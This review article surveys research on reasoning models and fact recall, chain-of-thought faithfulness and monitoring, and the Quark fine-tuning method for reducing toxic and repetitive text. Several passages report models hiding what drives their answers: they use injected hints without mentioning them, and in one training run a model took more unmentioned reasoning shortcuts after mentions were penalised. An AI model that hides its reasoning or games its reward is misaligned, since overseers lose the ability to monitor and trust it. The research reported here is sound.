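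Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning helped even with factual questions that need no intermediate steps. To find out why, the team took the facts from Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning, removed any that revealed the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. This short list recovered most of the benefit. For instance, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal on its own, but it could when the list included the first nine.

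That experiment is very close to the second stage of Generated Knowledge Prompting, although Gekhman and colleagues don't cite the earlier paper. They also found that replacing the reasoning with repetitions of "Let me think.", which contains no facts, raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one benchmark and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model apparently uses the extra tokens for computation that the text doesn't show.

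A model mostly recalls facts it has already stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts a model had stored but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it had not stored.

On the same two benchmarks, reasoning with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% and 71.1% of the time, compared with 26.4% and 32.2% when at least one fact was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts whose facts passed a web-search check, a step that Generated Knowledge Prompting lacks, raised overall accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% and from 56.9% to 59.8%.

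### Does the written reasoning drive the answer?

With Generated Knowledge Prompting, the model also answers without the generated statement, so it is easy to see whether the statement changed the answer. The effect of a long chain of thought is harder to judge. This matters for safety because many researchers hope to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning, which works only if the reasoning is related to what the model does.

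Lanham, Chen and colleagues edited models' reasoning in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) and found that its influence on the answer varied widely between tasks. Recent work suggests that task difficulty explains much of this variation. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained small classifiers called probes to predict a model's final answer from its internal activations. On MMLU, a test that mostly requires recall, the probes could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text showed any sign of a decision. On hard graduate-level science questions, the probes improved gradually during the reasoning. Stopping early saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy.

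In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used probes on a model's activations and could usually predict its answer before it had written any reasoning. Changing the activations the probes identified often changed the answer, so those activations helped cause it.

Models also leave out things that influenced them. In Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into questions, and the models often used a hint without mentioning it. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) found that reasoning models mention such influences much more reliably than other models, but caution that the tests are artificial.

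In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) ran the test most similar to giving a model a false statement in Generated Knowledge Prompting. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning and made it continue from there. With the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, the error led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school maths, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. The maths errors were a different kind from the others, but further tests with matched errors also suggested that difficulty was the main cause of the differences in these rates.

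Jia and Mu see a problem here for anyone monitoring a model's reasoning. On easy questions the text has little effect on the answer, and on hard ones an error spreads before a monitor can step in. Their worry about hard questions seems overstated, since a monitor could still withhold the final answer.

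## Quark, which trains a model away from toxic and repetitive text

Quark, short for "Quantized Reward Konditioning", fine-tunes a model using scores given to text the model has generated. After training, the only addition to the model's input is one token before the prompt.

A score for a whole text doesn't show which tokens to change. PPO handles this with a value function, which often doubles the number of parameters to train, as Lu and colleagues note. Quark instead turns the score into a label and trains the model to write text that fits the label.

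### Sorting the samples

Training repeats a short loop:

1. The model generates a text for every training prompt, and a reward function scores each one. The texts and their scores go into a pool that grows with every round.
2. The algorithm sorts the whole pool by score and cuts it into equal groups, or quantiles. Each quantile has its own reward token, which is a new entry in the model's vocabulary.
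3. The model trains on texts from every quantile, with the matching reward token in front of the prompt.
4. The model generates new texts with the top quantile's token in front. These join the pool, and the algorithm sorts it again.

Suppose there are six prompts and three quantiles, and a higher score is better. The first row below shows invented scores for the first six texts. The next round adds texts that score 0.5, 0.75, 0.8, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.95.

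| Pool | Bottom quantile | Middle quantile | Top quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.7, 0.9 |
| Second round | 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.75, 0.8 | 0.85, 0.9, 0.92, 0.95 |

The text that scored 0.7 drops from the top quantile to the middle one, although its score hasn't changed. The average score in the top quantile rises from 0.80 to 0.905, so the model now trains on better text paired with the top token. After training, users put that token in front of every prompt.

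Specifying a reward in advance is an idea from robotics and game-playing research. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict actions from past events and a desired total reward, so that specifying a high reward would produce good play. Their model learned from a fixed set of recordings, whereas Quark keeps generating new samples. Quark's reward tokens are modelled on CTRL's control codes, but the quality of the text each token represents rises as the pool of samples improves.

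### The training objective

In each training step, the algorithm picks a quantile *k* at random and then a prompt *x* and text *y* from it. It adjusts the weights to increase the average value of

log π(y | x, rₖ) − β · Σₜ KLₜ(ρ ‖ π)

where π is the model being trained, ρ is the original model and rₖ is the reward token. The first term is ordinary language modelling, which makes the text more probable after its prompt and token. The second is a KL penalty, added up over every position *t* in the text:

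KLₜ(ρ ‖ π) = Σᵥ ρ(v) · log [ ρ(v) / π(v) ]

This sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the new model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the penalty at that position is 0.51. This is then multiplied by β, which was 0.05 in the toxicity experiment.

PPO usually estimates the divergence from the tokens the model generates, whereas Quark calculates it exactly at each position, which removes the sampling noise. Quark also measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its penalty is largest when the new model almost rules out tokens that the original often used. Quark has fewer settings to tune because it has no value function and no limit on the size of each update.

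### Less toxic text from GPT-2

RealToxicityPrompts is a set of 100,000 sentence openings chosen to draw toxic text from language models. Lu and colleagues used 85,000 of them to train GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) with five quantiles. The scores came from Perspective API, a Google service that rates how toxic a comment is. Google defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make someone leave a discussion.

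For the test, the team used nucleus sampling to generate 25 texts from each of 10,000 non-toxic prompts. They also tried story openings from WritingPrompts, a dataset Quark had not trained on. In the table, "toxic" is the chance that at least one of the 25 texts is toxic.

| Model | Toxic, test prompts | Perplexity | Toxic, story prompts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 0.520 | 11.31 | 0.610 | 12.99 |
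| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 | 0.050 | 91.16 |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 32.41 | 0.156 | 42.53 |
| PPO | 0.044 | 14.27 | 0.048 | 15.49 |
| Quark | 0.035 | 12.47 | 0.018 | 14.49 |

GPT-2 looks worse in the first column than it would to someone reading one text at a time. If every text carried the same independent risk, 0.520 would mean that about 3% of single texts were toxic, and 0.035 that about 0.14% were. The real averages are probably somewhat higher because some prompts are riskier than others.

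Training on scores clearly worked better than training on clean text. Training GPT-2 further on non-toxic web text only lowered the chance of a toxic result to 0.360. Quark's perplexity also stayed close to the original model's, but this is an imperfect sign of quality. Perplexity was measured with GPT-2 XL, a larger model of the same family, so it favours text that still resembles GPT-2's.

One prompt begins "The reason why the Muslims were unable to". The original GPT-2 continued it with an execution and a slaughter, while the Quark version continued it with a lack of the infrastructure to support a city. The second continuation is much less inflammatory, but the reward does not measure whether it is true.

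Quark also did slightly better than PPO at changing sentiment, producing positive continuations of negative prompts 46.6% of the time, compared with 43.1%.

### Less repetition, with help from another method

For repetition, the reward was a simple formula:

diversity = (1 − rep₂) · (1 − rep₃) · (1 − rep₄)

Here rep₂ is the share of two-word sequences that repeat an earlier one in the same text, and rep₃ and rep₄ are the same share for three- and four-word sequences. If rep₂ is 0.25, rep₃ is 0.10 and rep₄ is 0.05, the reward is 0.75 × 0.90 × 0.95 ≈ 0.64.

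The team used the smallest GPT-2 model and Wikipedia text, and tested with greedy decoding because it produces the most repetition. They generated half the samples in the pool greedily and half with nucleus sampling, so the model would train on both repetitive and normal prose.

The main competing method was unlikelihood training, an earlier method whose first author, Sean Welleck, also co-authored Quark. Unlikelihood training penalizes each token on a list of unwanted ones, such as words that have already appeared, by −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. The penalty is 2.30 if *p* is 0.9 and 0.11 if *p* is 0.1.

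| Training | Diversity | Perplexity on Wikipedia | Human rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.04 | 24.23 | 1.96 |
| Quark | 0.35 | 26.22 | 2.77 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.61 | 28.57 | 3.00 |
| Quark and unlikelihood | 0.67 | 27.97 | 3.87 |

Quark on its own did worse than unlikelihood training at reducing repetition. Lu and colleagues don't find this surprising, because unlikelihood training directly changes the probabilities of repeated tokens, while Quark learns only from a score for the whole text. This suggests that Quark is most useful for problems like toxicity, which are hard to express as a penalty on particular tokens.

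The combination of Quark and unlikelihood training did much better than either method alone, and raters scored it close to the 4.07 they gave the real Wikipedia text. Raters agreed only moderately with each other, but a gain of 0.87 points over unlikelihood training alone is large. The gain would matter less with nucleus sampling, which already avoids most repetition.

### Why Quark keeps the bad samples

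Quark's training includes toxic text, even though the aim is to get rid of it. To see whether this was necessary, the team tried training only on the best quantile. On the validation prompts, the chance of a toxic text fell further, from 0.035 to 0.014. But the number of distinct word pairs relative to the length of the text also fell, from 0.79 to 0.43, and perplexity rose from 12.72 to 21.92.

Lu and colleagues suspect that the model overfitted to the texts in the best quantile, which is only a fifth of the pool when there are five quantiles. Training on all the quantiles gives the model far more text, and the reward tokens keep it from imitating the bad examples when it is given the highest reward token.

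The new samples matter too. The chance of a toxic text was 0.183 when the original model generated all the samples, and 0.146 when the team removed the reward tokens and trained on the best samples. Using more quantiles lowered toxicity further but slightly reduced language quality.

The KL penalty mattered less than its role in PPO might suggest. Removing it lowered the chance of a toxic text from 0.035 to 0.031 and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Quark trains the model on its own generated text, much of it unremarkable, and this may be enough to keep the model from drifting far. Replacing the exact penalty with a PPO-style estimate raised perplexity to 13.86, which was worse than using no penalty.

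### How good is the evidence?

Perspective API supplied both the training reward and the test scores, so a model could improve its results by learning to write toxic text that Perspective fails to detect. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar result from a small training run. After training penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, hacking-related terms became 61% rarer, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

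Human raters provided a more independent check on Quark by comparing pairs of texts for 100 prompts from each dataset, with three raters per pair. They judged Quark's text less toxic than the original GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons on the RealToxicityPrompts sample, and more toxic in 7%. So the improvement is not just an artefact of Perspective, although the raters apparently saw no difference in most comparisons.

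However, the human ratings only partly support Lu and colleagues' claim that raters found Quark's text less toxic than every baseline's on both datasets. On RealToxicityPrompts, their table shows Quark tied with PPO at 12% each, and also tied with the model trained further on non-toxic text. Quark beat PPO on the story prompts, by 15% to 8%, and raters found it more fluent than PPO on both datasets.

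Quark's automatic toxicity score was 0.035 and PPO's was 0.044, which means that about 350 of the 10,000 prompts led to a toxic text with Quark and about 440 with PPO. The gap is too large to be due to chance in the choice of prompts, but it could be due to chance in training, because the team lacked the computing power for enough repeated runs and reported no error bars. They also wrote the PPO baseline themselves, so the comparison depends partly on how well they tuned it. The safer conclusion is that Quark roughly matched PPO with a simpler method.

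Both models were small even for 2022, so the results say little about how Quark would work on a model the size of InstructGPT.

Lu and colleagues caution that Quark encourages certain behaviour but does not guarantee that a model will never produce toxic text. They also warn that it inherits the biases of its scorer. If a detector wrongly rates a dialect as rude, for example, Quark will train the model to avoid that dialect. They expect Quark to improve as detectors improve.

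The Quark paper also discusses misuse, since someone could reverse the reward to make a model more toxic. Even a model trained as intended has a token that makes it produce its worst text. The team suggests deleting the tokens for the bad quantiles before releasing a model, which they say would reduce the problem without removing it.

### Unlearning now usually means something else

In Quark, "unlearning" means making an unwanted behaviour rarer. Researchers now mostly use the word for removing the influence of particular training data or knowledge, such as someone's private records or instructions for making a weapon. Quark doesn't attempt this. It trains the model to produce text of every quality, so the model can still write toxic text when given a lower reward token.

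### Reward tokens beside DPO and GRPO

Few developers now train models the way Quark does. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement learning as the typical stages after pretraining. DPO directly trains the model on pairs of answers to raise the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes DPO as simpler but less flexible than reinforcement learning on fresh samples.

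According to the same guide, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the dominant choice for reasoning models. GRPO generates several answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the standard deviation. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and two out of four are right, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

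GRPO is a modification of PPO, but like Quark, it has no value function and judges each sample against other samples. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent work favours methods without a value function, so Quark was early in dropping it. One advantage of GRPO is that it compares answers to the same prompt. Quark sorts texts from all prompts together, so a text can reach the top quantile partly because its prompt was harmless.

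Some more specialised work still uses reward tokens. *RC-GRPO* (2026) trains agents that call software tools, using one token for successful attempts and another for failures, and combines this with GRPO. *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats Quark as a close forerunner but objects that it needs a reward model during training. It also argues that sorting texts into score ranges may only teach a model to imitate each range, which limits improvement beyond the range's average quality. That seems right for a single round of Quark, but less so for the full loop, where new samples keep raising the standard of the top quantile.

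### Side effects in later aligned models

The loss of variety when Quark trained only on its best samples has a parallel in West's later work. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compared the base model Llama-3.1 with four aligned versions, which had further training to be helpful and safe. None was trained with Quark, so the results are evidence about common training methods rather than a test of Quark.

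When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned models strongly favoured 7. Llama's official instruction-tuned version produced it most of the time. The base models' answers were much closer to uniform, but 7 was still the most common, so the further training may have amplified an existing bias.

West and Potts also had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could read their probabilities and counter the most likely move. A perfectly random player would win as often as it lost. The 70-billion-parameter base model's win rate was 15.0 percentage points below its loss rate. For the aligned versions, the gap ranged from 21.3 points, for the one with only supervised fine-tuning, to 50.1 points.

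In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base models' poems the most original in every comparison. The aligned models seemed to trade originality for pleasantness.
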